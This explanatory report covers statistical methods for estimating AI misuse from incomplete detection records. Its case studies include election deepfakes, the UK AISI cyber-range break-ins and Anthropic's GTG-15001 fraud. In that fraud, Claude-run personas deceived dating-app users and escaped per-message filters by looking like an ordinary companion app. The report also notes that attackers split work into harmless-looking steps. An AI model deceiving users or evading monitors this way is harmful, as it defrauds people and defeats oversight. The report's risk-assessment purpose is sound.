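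A search of the AI Incident Database for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, counted two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 total came from 12 entries, and nearly all of it from a few that covered many users at once, including one based on a statement by OpenAI. One company's decision to publish a figure can therefore outweigh all the other entries in a count like this.

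Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than totals because, if the share of cases detected stays constant, it cancels out when an analyst divides one year's count by another's, even if the share is unknown. Assuming a constant share is reasonable for many kinds of accident but less safe for misuse, because providers keep changing their filters to catch more of it. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate for a quantity when the top of its plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

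Counts for the most recent months need a separate correction because cases take time to find. If investigators have usually found 40% of a month's final count by the time they publish, a count of 20 suggests a final count of about 50. Without this correction, each new report will tend to show a recent fall in misuse even when misuse is steady.

### When hidden cases differ from known ones

Dividing the number of detected cases by the share of misuse that is detected corrects the total, but not the proportions of different kinds of misuse. Epidemiologists have the same problem early in an outbreak. People with severe symptoms go to hospital and are recorded, while many with mild symptoms stay at home, so the disease looks deadlier than it is. According to *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, every proposed correction needs outside data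 to compare the recorded cases with all cases.

Recorded cases of AI misuse can seem more or less serious than misuse as a whole. Investigators are more likely to look into a large theft than a small one, so recorded thefts are larger on average than thefts overall. But a trained spy hides better than a teenager, so the records understate attackers' average skill. Commercial interests also affect which cases are recorded. *A tale of two cybers* argues that security firms track only some threats, publish only some of what they track, and favour high-end attacks on prominent victims. Civil society groups that cannot pay for protection tend to be left out of the firms' reports. An assessor who used these reports to list likely targets would give too little weight to activists and charities.

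If the hidden cases differ from the known ones, collecting more cases can make the bias worse. For example, a service might have 900 amateurs and 100 skilled attackers misusing it, so 10% are skilled. The provider catches 10% of the amateurs and 5% of the skilled attackers, or 90 and 5 people, so skilled attackers make up only about 5% of its cases. It then trains a better filter on those cases, most of which involve amateurs. The new filter catches 40% of the amateurs but still only 5% of the skilled attackers, or 360 and 5 people. The provider now has almost four times as many cases, but the skilled share has dropped to 1.4%.

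*Dynamic Amplification of Risk-Estimate Bias Through Differential Detection* (2026) uses a medical simulation to illustrate how large such errors can get. Simulated patients who had recently had a disease were three times as likely to get it as those who had not. When detection was incomplete but equal for everyone, the recorded ratio was 2.9, close to the true value of 3. When detection varied moderately with a patient's recorded history, the ratio was 14, and with strong variation it was 49. Increasing detection could give a more accurate record of who had been ill and still distort the ratio further. An AI provider that watches for the return of people it has banned, and watches everyone else less closely, could be misled in the same way into believing that nearly all misuse comes from repeat offenders.

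A case that took investigators a year to find probably resembles the unseen cases more than one they found in an hour does. Analysts can therefore compare cases found slowly with cases found quickly to judge in which direction the unseen cases are likely to differ from the known ones.

An analyst can also calculate how bad the problem could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends upper and lower bounds of the kind developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the unreported fraction grows. Suppose investigators have found 40 of 100 attacks, and AI directed 30 of those 40. If AI directed none of the unseen 60, the true share is 30%, and if it directed all of them, the share is 90%. If investigators had found only 3 of the 100 attacks, the bounds would exclude almost nothing. Any precise figure would then depend on an assumption about the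 unseen attacks, which the analyst should state.

### Whether banned accounts became more dangerous

Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts scoring medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second. Better detection may explain part of this rise, and an analyst can calculate how much detection would have had to change to explain all of it.

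The calculation uses odds, which here means the number of higher-risk accounts for each lower-risk one. In the first half the odds were 33.5 ÷ 66.5, or 0.50. In the second half they were 56.1 ÷ 43.9, or 1.28. These are the odds among the accounts that Anthropic caught, and they depend on two things:

Recorded odds = true odds × (detection share for higher-risk accounts ÷ detection share for lower-risk accounts)

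If the true odds did not change, the ratio in brackets must have grown by a factor of 1.28 ÷ 0.50, or about 2.5. For example, Anthropic might have caught 10% of each group in the first half, then 25% of the higher-risk accounts and still 10% of the others in the second. Doubling the detection rate for both groups would not change the observed odds. General investment in detection can therefore explain the rise only if it improved detection more for the higher-risk accounts.

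Dividing one percentage by the other gives 1.7, the increase Anthropic reported. That figure fairly describes the change in the share, but it understates how much detection would have had to shift.

Intermediate cases are more likely than either extreme. The table shows what the second-half share would have been if Anthropic's relative ability to detect the two groups had not changed since the first half.

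| How much easier higher-risk accounts became to detect, relative to others | Second-half share after correction | Change from 33.5% |
|---|---|---|
| No easier | 56% | Large rise |
| 1.5 times | 46% | Moderate rise |
| 2 times | 39% | Small rise |
| 2.5 times | 34% | Almost none |
| 3 times | 30% | Fall |

A 2.5-fold shift within a year is large but believable. Attackers who use AI agents spread their work over many steps that look harmless individually, so a filter that starts to examine whole sessions could suddenly catch many more of them. Chance is a much weaker explanation. The gap between the two shares was 22.6 percentage points, and if each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would typically move that gap by only about three points.

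Scores may also have drifted because part of each one reflects how well Claude can do the harmful work. An identical request could score higher after Anthropic released a better model. That increase would reflect a real rise in risk, but no change in the people making the request.

Some other factor that differed between the two halves might explain the rise, and the E-value measures how strong that factor would have to be to explain all of it. For a ratio *RR*, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), so the ratio here, 1.67 (56.1 ÷ 33.5), gives about 2.7. The factor would have to be at least 2.7 times as common in the second half and also make a higher-risk score at least 2.7 times as likely. One factor to check is the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which 80% of the accounts misused. It fails the second condition, because Guru and colleagues found no meaningful difference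 in risk between people who used it and people who used the chat interface.

#### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could test these explanations with data that only it holds.

| Check | Result if attackers changed | Result if detection or scoring changed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the first half's filters on the second half's activity | The rise remains | Most of the rise disappears |
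| Rescore some first-half accounts with the second half's method | Scores stay about the same | Scores go up, if scoring drifted |
| Audit random accounts that no filter flagged | Higher-risk misuse becomes more common there too | Higher-risk misuse becomes rarer there, because filters now catch it |
| Look only at accounts that outsiders reported | The higher-risk share rises | The share barely moves |

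Random audits are the most direct of these checks, but they take a lot of work. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, investigators must read 10,000 accounts, on average, to find one. They can read fewer by sampling suspicious-looking accounts more heavily and then adjusting the estimate to correct for the oversampling.

Reports from outsiders also allow a calculation that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose outside groups identify 20 higher-risk accounts, and Anthropic's filters had already caught 12 of them. The filters caught 60% of a group selected without them, so their detection share is perhaps 60%. If they caught 60 accounts in all, the true number is about 100. Repeating this for each half-year and risk group would show whether relative detection really changed. But careless people are easier for both filters and outsiders to notice, and when the two tend to find the same people,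 the calculation overestimates the detection share and underestimates the true number.

The published technique data cannot show whether attackers changed their behaviour or the filter got better at spotting work inside breached systems. Either would explain why recorded use of Claude inside those systems rose somewhat in the second half. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques hardly changed, which suggests that there was no complete change in who got caught.

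Some of the rise is probably real, since several companies found AI-directed attacks later in 2026. But a forecaster who treats the full jump from 33.5% to 56.1% as a change in attackers is assuming that relative detection did not improve at all. Comparisons with later years will be even harder because Anthropic has since expanded its filters to catch techniques associated with high scores. Its next set of banned accounts should therefore look more dangerous even if attackers do nothing new.

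### Updating a forecast from three detected events

Assessors can use an estimate of the share of misuse that is detected directly in a revised forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor expects a certain kind of attack once every two years on average, and investigators detect three over the next year.

The assessor starts by writing the forecast as a Gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible yearly frequency is. Two numbers define the curve, a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 1. The shape acts as an imagined count of events already seen, and the rate, despite its name, as the number of years spent watching. Dividing the shape by the rate gives the average forecast of 0.5 events a year.

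The three detected events are then added to the half event, which makes 3.5. The assessor also has to add the new year of watching to the old one. If investigators notice every attack, this is a full year and the total is two. If they notice only a fraction *d* of attacks, the year is worth only *d* years of perfect watching, and the total is 1 + d. Dividing the events by the years gives the new estimate:

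New estimate = 3.5 ÷ (1 + d)

| Detection share (*d*) | Three events ÷ *d* | New estimate per year | 95% range | Chance of three or more detections if the old forecast was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.4 to 4.0 | 1 in 20 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.33 | 0.6 to 5.3 | 1 in 75 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.18 | 0.8 to 7.3 | 1 in 4,000 |

In the last row, the new estimate is barely more than three attacks, even though finding three when investigators notice only a tenth of attacks suggests there were about 30. The estimate stays low because the old forecast counts as much as a full year in which every attack was noticed, while the new evidence counts as a tenth of such a year. Under that forecast, 30 attacks a year was practically impossible, and three detections are not enough to outweigh it.

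An assessor should not simply accept 3.18. With a detection share of 0.1, the chance of detecting three or more attacks under the old forecast was about 1 in 4,000. Either the forecast was far too confident or the detection share is much higher. If the forecast rested on little more than intuition, it should get less weight. Counting it as a tenth of a year of evidence instead of a full year, with the same average of 0.5, gives new estimates of 2.8, 5.1 and 15 for the three detection shares. The choice of starting weight can therefore matter more than the data, so the assessor should set it before seeing any cases.

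The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. If one group carried out all three attacks, the assessor should estimate the number of groups and the number of attacks per group separately.

### Learning about disasters from near misses

Nobody can wait for three events of the worst kinds of misuse. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with reactor meltdowns. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has addressed it by estimating how close each serious incident came to damaging a reactor's core.

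Two incidents show why this is worth doing. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at low power and someone realised after about 20 minutes that the valve was open, so the plant suffered no serious damage. In March 1979, the corresponding valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

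The programme works from incident reports that plants must file, which can provide plenty of evidence about the risk of a meltdown even in a year without one. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a model of the plant, then calculate the chance that the remaining protections would also have failed. They call an event a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

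The same reasoning can apply to the small group that wants to make a dangerous chemical mixture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group that already has the ingredients has a 10% chance of preparing the mixture and, if it does, a 20% chance of delivering it. The group then has a 2% chance of carrying out an attack if nobody intervenes. Suppose also that providers and police find and stop five groups at this stage in one year.

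If the five known groups are half of all such groups, another five carried on unseen. With a 2% chance of an attack per group each year, the expected number of attacks is 5 × 2%, or 0.1 a year. If the five are only a tenth of the total, another 45 carried on unseen, and the expected number is 45 × 2%, or 0.9 a year. The expected number of attacks is nine times as high in the second case, even though the known cases are the same.

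Nuclear regulators largely avoid this problem because they know how many reactors there are and operators must report failures. AI providers would have to build the equivalent record themselves, by logging blocked attempts and how far each user got. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* makes a similar point about AI failures in general, and notes that aviation has a mature system for reporting near misses confidentially, while other fields have less standardised ones.

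The bigger difference is that attackers look for a route on which every protection is weak. With equipment such as valves, engineers can often multiply the probabilities of failure, because they can infer little about one protection from the failure of another. Refusing a request may end the attempt, or it may send the group to another model where the remaining steps are easier, so the intervention that produced the data can also change the 2%. The Russian-speaking spies adapted to defences continuously, using AI agents that rebuilt their malware whenever a security product recognised it.

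The count of near misses can also mislead because people adapt to safeguards. A fall in stuck valves is good news, but a fall in blocked chemical requests may mean either that fewer people are trying or that they have moved to a model with no filters. Near misses are still very useful for showing which steps people can complete and which protection stopped them. However, an analyst should recalculate the odds after every change in safeguards, and should not treat a falling count as a falling risk without evidence about where the users went.

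### How old evidence expires

A valve failure from ten years ago can still be informative because reactors change slowly, but AI models change within ten months. The misuse that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only reported case involving its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission.

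There are several possible reasons why the misuse cases involved weaker models. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce what its Mythos models can do in harmful cyber tasks. Attackers may also have lacked access to the new models, needed time to adopt them, or hidden their use better. Whatever the reason, the cases provide almost no evidence about what the same people would do with the strongest models.

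Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show how much can change during such a lag. Before April 2026, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview then completed it. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

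On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median figures of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, against $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both models devised their own experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

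In a threat model, this result is evidence for raising the estimated chance that attackers succeed once they have some access. It does not show that criminals can now break into any well-defended company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the test began from "a position of assumed compromise", as the institute puts it in a passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result therefore provides little evidence about how often attackers would get in from outside, and no evidence about how many attackers there are.

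Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. This is sensible for estimates of what AI can do. Estimates that rely on providers' safeguards may also soon be outdated, because the institute thinks open-weight models could have comparable skills in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Attackers could then use those skills without any provider monitoring them.

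### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

If observations of misuse lag behind the models, assessors have to forecast part of the gap, so it helps to know in which direction such forecasts are usually wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions by several groups against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, as did the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for six months ahead would have been fairly accurate if read as predictions for six to 18 months ahead.

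AI also progressed faster than Todd projected in a March 2025 article, which gave figures for what it would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. The UK institute's forecasts of cyber capability proved too low even though it kept raising them throughout 2026, CursDeGuvernare reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 had more mixed results. Most respondents expected rapid progress, and their median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. The exception was Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that Murray and colleagues later used as a risk indicator, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a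 hacking test.

The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. This result alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten. But the written reasons show that many respondents did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help, and Epoch AI counts this as a real mistake.

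None of these exercises scored forecasts of misuse. The same respondents overestimated how worried the American public would become about technology, so forecasters can underestimate what models can do and still overestimate how people will react. The record supports raising estimates of future capability, especially in cyber, but it does not justify raising the estimated number of attackers by the same factor, because that number depends on motives, money and policing as well as on AI.

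### Giving recent cases more weight

Throwing out everything older than a certain date wastes information, while treating all cases alike lets old ones dominate. A simple compromise is to give each case a weight that halves at regular intervals:

Weight = 0.5^(age ÷ half-life)

With a half-life of six months, a new case counts as one, a case from six months ago as a half and a case from a year ago as a quarter. The same weights apply to the time spent watching, because discounting only the cases would make misuse look rarer just because the evidence was old.

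Suppose a provider detected 2, 4 and then 9 cases in three successive half-years, and that its detection share stayed the same.

| Half-year | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Latest | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 15 | | 11.5 | 0.875 |

Without weights, the average is 15 cases in 1.5 years, or 10 a year. With weights, it is 11.5 ÷ 0.875, or about 13 a year. The provider would then divide by its detection share as before. The latest half-year alone implies 18 a year, so the weighted figure still lags behind a rising trend, but it is steadier than a figure based on a single half-year. In the Gamma calculation, the weighted cases replace the three events, and the weighted years (multiplied by *d*) replace the single year. Old evidence then gradually loses its influence, and the estimate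 moves back towards the original forecast.

The half-life of evidence should depend on the quantity being estimated. According to Paris Peace Forum, the length of the cyber tasks that models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months at the start of 2026, compared with closer to eight months in an estimate made three months earlier. Evidence about the success rates of AI-assisted attacks may therefore need a half-life of only a few months. Evidence about who wants to attack whom can stay useful for years, since ransomware crews want money whichever model they use. Evidence that an attack failed also goes out of date sooner than evidence that one succeeded. A crew that failed to break in with a 2025 model may succeed with a 2026 model, but a method that worked in 2025 probably still works against anyone who has not fixed the flaw.

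An analyst can test several half-lives by using each to forecast the latest six months of data from earlier data and seeing which comes closest. After a major release, however, all of them may forecast poorly. When a model can do something that no earlier model could, as in Zero Energy, the analyst should start a new estimate for that capability and use the old cases only for the parts of the threat model that the release left unchanged.

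## Judging what it means when a predicted harm has not appeared

The estimates so far have started from misuse that somebody found, but sometimes nobody has found any. A developer may have predicted a certain kind of attack for 2025 and 2026 and have no recorded case by the end of 2026. It then has to decide whether to lower the forecast, keep it or look harder for cases, and the lack of recorded cases is compatible with all three.

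### Five explanations for an empty record

The forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right about the harm but too early. Safeguards may have stopped people, or fear of punishment may have deterred them. The harm may have happened without anyone noticing, or people may have caused it with tools other than AI.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What should change |
|---|---|---|
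| The forecast was wrong | People with a motive had capable models for a long time, nothing stopped them, and investigators who would have noticed the harm found none | Lower the estimate, starting with the quantity that was wrong |
| The forecast was early | Precursors become more common, or tests show models approaching the necessary skill | Keep the estimate and set a new date |
| Safeguards or deterrence worked | Logs show serious attempts that failed, and misuse is more common where the safeguard or law is missing | Keep the safeguard, and record the risk without it separately |
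| Nobody noticed the harm | Random audits or late discoveries turn up old cases | Lower the detection share and widen the range |
| People used other tools | The same harm continues without AI | Lower the estimate of uplift, but not of the harm |

These explanations can lead to opposite decisions. If a filter is why nobody has made a chemical weapon with a model's help, removing it because no harm has appeared will bring the danger back. If nobody wanted the model's help, the filter only gets in the way of honest chemists. Logs of refused requests help distinguish these cases, but each refusal is weak evidence, since the person may have been curious or got the answer from another model.

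When a predicted harm has not appeared, an assessor can say every year that the forecast was early. An assessor who gives this explanation should therefore also give a new date and name a sign expected before then, such as a rise in precursors to the harm.

### What zero detected events can rule out

Even without knowing why the record is empty, an assessor can calculate how common the harm could still be. If events happen independently at a steady rate of λ a year, and investigators watch for *t* years with a detection share of *d*, the chance that they detect none is:

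P(none detected) = e^(−λ × t × d)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have led to at least one detection more than 95% of the time. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the bound is:

Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ (t × d)

If investigators detect every attack and have recorded none in two years, the upper bound is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 attacks a year. If they detect only one attack in five, the bound is 3 ÷ (2 × 0.2), or 7.5 a year, so 15 attacks could have taken place over the two years without appearing in the record.

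The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, so it should not replace the forecast. The Gamma calculation used earlier for three detected events also works when there are none. A forecast of 0.5 events a year, weighted as one year of evidence, falls to 0.17 after two years with no detected events if investigators detect every case, but only to 0.36 if they detect one in five.

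Neither calculation can rule out a rare catastrophe. If one assessor expects a disaster every year and another expects one every century, two quiet years favour the second assessor by about seven to one, because the chance of two quiet years is 14% under the first forecast and 98% under the second. But two quiet years cannot distinguish a forecast of one disaster every century from a forecast of one every thousand years, since the chances are 98% and 99.8%. Forecasts of biological attacks mostly concern events this rare. To bring the upper bound down to one event a century, investigators would need 300 years of perfect detection without a case.

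Investigators would almost certainly notice an attack that killed thousands of people, even if they missed AI's part in it, so the main limit on the evidence about such attacks is the short observation period. Looking for precursors can partly make up for this because they are more common. In the earlier example, a group that already had the ingredients for a chemical mixture had a 2% chance of carrying out an attack. If investigators with perfect detection found no such group in two years, the upper bound would be 1.5 groups a year, and therefore 0.03 attacks a year. That is one-fiftieth of the bound from the absence of attacks alone, although it is only as reliable as the 2% estimate.

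The formula also assumes a constant rate, so the count of years without the harm has to start again when a company releases a model that can do something new.

### What people feared in 2024 and what researchers counted

About 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote in 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (2024), and many observers feared that AI fakes would overwhelm the elections. WBHM's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* describes the "nightmare situation" as a bombshell image, video or recording that came out within a day of the vote. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The call does not seem to have made much difference to the result, though it looked like the start of what people had feared.

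Researchers then tried to count the fakes. The magazine WIRED listed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, and the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, listed 133 deepfakes. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* reports that the International Panel on the Information Environment found 215 cases of deepfake disinformation across 50 countries with competitive national elections. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 231 deepfakes around the US presidential election alone, more than any of the worldwide lists.

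The totals evidently depend on what researchers counted and where they looked. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) report in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* that another study found roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' posts about that election on X were AI-generated. The lists therefore include only cases that someone thought worth recording, and a short list does not show that there were few fakes.

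#### The argument that the fear was exaggerated

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases on WIRED's list. They acknowledge that the list may have many gaps, but their argument depends more on what the cases contained than on how complete the list is. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters.

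For each of the other 39, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden call. One project found that "cheap fakes", made by ordinary means such as slowing down a video, were seven times as common in misinformation about the US election as AI-generated content. This is good evidence for the explanation that people used other tools.

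Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that spreading a falsehood is harder than making one, and that the people most willing to believe it usually agree with its message already. Before 2024, they predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and they note that earlier warnings of AI misinformation accompanied OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. When forecasts of a harm fail repeatedly, it is less convincing to say that the latest one was merely early.

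*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another reason why deception was less common than expected. Influencers, political consultants and others who made AI content tended to make its origin obvious or use it to promote someone, to limit their legal and reputational risks. If so, deterrence prevented some deception, which could become more common if those risks fell. The man behind the Biden call, for example, was fined $6 million under rules older than the technology.

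Safeguards are a weaker explanation for why the harm has not appeared. OpenAI's systems rejected a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates, but Schneier on Security describes the company's ban on political uses as ineffective and such uses as widespread. The refusals show that people wanted the images, but not how many of them failed to get the images another way.

#### Effects that the counts leave out

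A count of fakes can't show whether they changed anyone's mind or how they affected people's trust in real evidence. Once voters know that a recording could be fake, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this danger is real but treat it as separate from misinformation.

Researchers who stress these effects have a fair point that nobody has measured them, but they have not shown that the effects are large. They could ask the same people about their trust in elections over several years, or record how often politicians call genuine recordings fake. Until someone has such data, the assessor should keep a wide range for this part of the estimate.

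One year in which no fake decided an election is enough to reject the idea that fakes decide most elections, but not the idea that they decide a few. Suppose no fake decided an election in any of the 50 countries in the panel's count, and that researchers would have recognised one that had. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a fake decides an election is then 3 ÷ 50, or about 6%. If researchers would have recognised only one in five such fakes, the bound is nearly 30%.

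### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Researchers got better evidence by examining everything in a defined sample instead of waiting for reports. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes. About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1% of all views on X.

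Because the team tested its detector on images whose origin it had checked, the share of fakes that it missed can be estimated. The detector caught 77.9% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images. If *p* is the true share of fakes, then:

0.779 × p + 0.008 × (1 − p) = 0.059

This gives a *p* of about 6.6%, slightly above the recorded figure. Undetected images therefore explain little of the low impact, at least for public posts. The study did not cover video or private messages, and the test set contained only fakes that people had identified. Livernoche and colleagues also found that realistic fabricated images, though rare, got more views than most other political fakes. They worry more about a few convincing images at a tense moment than about many poor ones.

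#### The US midterms

A month before the November 2026 midterm elections, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the warning of 2024. This time there was plenty of AI content. By the last weekend before the elections, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified close to 300 AI-generated ads, on which more than $187 million had been spent. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* puts spending on such ads in 2024 at about $50,000. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the 2026 ads.

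Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an earlier count from September, explains that the group found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its staff's judgement, and that it certainly missed some. More thorough searching could account for part of the growth since 2024, but detection would need to have improved more than 3,000-fold to account for all of it.

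Many of the candidates supported by the AI-generated ads lost. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, released an ad that showed his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, but El-Sayed won. In KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), strategists said such ads were often too absurd to persuade anyone, but this was their opinion and not a measured effect. Many polls had predicted the Democrats' landslide, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. If an ad had changed the vote of one voter in a hundred, the effect would not have been visible in such a result.

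Covert foreign campaigns also seem to have achieved little. CNA reports that Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 150,000 posts on X to target US, Israeli and French politics at once. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mostly from within their own circles. The expected surge around election day did not appear. But the US government had cut back its election protection teams in 2025, and some social media companies had shrunk their safety teams. With fewer people watching, the lack of a visible surge is weaker evidence that none happened, although several AI companies set up election units of their own.

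There is little evidence that safeguards or laws kept the harm down. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, that found significant flaws in chatbots' safeguards. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

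Only some US states restrict deceptive AI content in elections, so candidates in states with and without these laws can be compared. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined websites, posts and emails from 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased, and campaigns rarely disclosed it. Candidates in states with such laws did not use measurably less of it overall, though they used modestly less in federal races. This counts against a general deterrent effect. But the study measured all kinds of AI content, while most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so they may still have discouraged the most deceptive content.

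Whether the original fear was exaggerated depends on which part of the forecast we judge. AI content did become common, about two years later than many expected, and in the US much of it came openly from campaigns. The estimate of how many votes a typical fake changes should come down. The estimate for a rare, realistic fake just before a close vote should hardly change, because two election seasons contain few opportunities for one. KPBS cites a survey in which 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms. The worry is widespread, but we can't tell whether trust has fallen without earlier answers to the same question.

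### Harms that grew with less attention

While researchers were looking for a fake that could swing an election, other people were using the same technology to make sexual images of women without their consent. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. In Britain, 15% of adults say they have seen deepfake pornographic images. The vast majority of "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, explicitly target women.

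The obstacles that limited election fakes hardly apply to fake sexual images. A political fake has to reach many people and change their minds, but a sexual image can do serious harm if it reaches one employer or a few classmates, even if they know it is fake. Many of the tools are free or cheap, and people can use them anonymously and without technical skill.

An EU ban on nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced. Lawmakers added the ban to the EU's AI Act through an amendment that came into force in July 2026. If reports of such images fall in 2027, the ban may have worked, but users may also have moved to software they run themselves. Surveys of victims would help separate these explanations, because a victim can report an image whichever tool produced it.

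#### A dating-app network with 4,700 AI personas

Fraud has also grown without a breakthrough. In 2024, a finance worker in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. A case that Anthropic published in September 2026 as GTG-15001 shows how AI can also deceive people in large numbers.

A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles users saw were AI personas run by Claude. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had a quota of messages and matches, and paid to get more.

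The studio hired real people to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls so that suspicious users could check that someone was there. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to send, and a third model made the profile pictures. The apps had a feature that hid how they worked and switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing them.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost argument does not apply here, because a few hundred dollars will pay for one fake video but not for thousands of conversations that continue day and night. The studio's users had also come to the apps looking for someone to talk to, so it did not have to find an audience.

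The network also shows why an empty record can mislead. Its instructions to Claude looked like an ordinary role-play or companion app's, and no single exchange revealed the payments or the deception. A filter that judged exchanges one at a time would have had a detection share, *d*, close to zero for this scheme, and the upper bound of 3 ÷ (t × d) grows without limit as *d* approaches zero. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of what the users lost, so the case is good evidence of scale but not of harm per victim.

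#### Unforeseen, or foreseen and given low priority

Experts had foreseen both kinds of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan named non-consensual images as a real danger in their essay on the 2024 elections, and set aside four financial scams on WIRED's list as a different problem. Anthropic had already found a simpler version of the dating scheme in 2025, a bot that wrote dating-app messages for scammers. People may not have foreseen the particular arrangement, in which paid humans covered for the personas and several companies' models each did part of the work.

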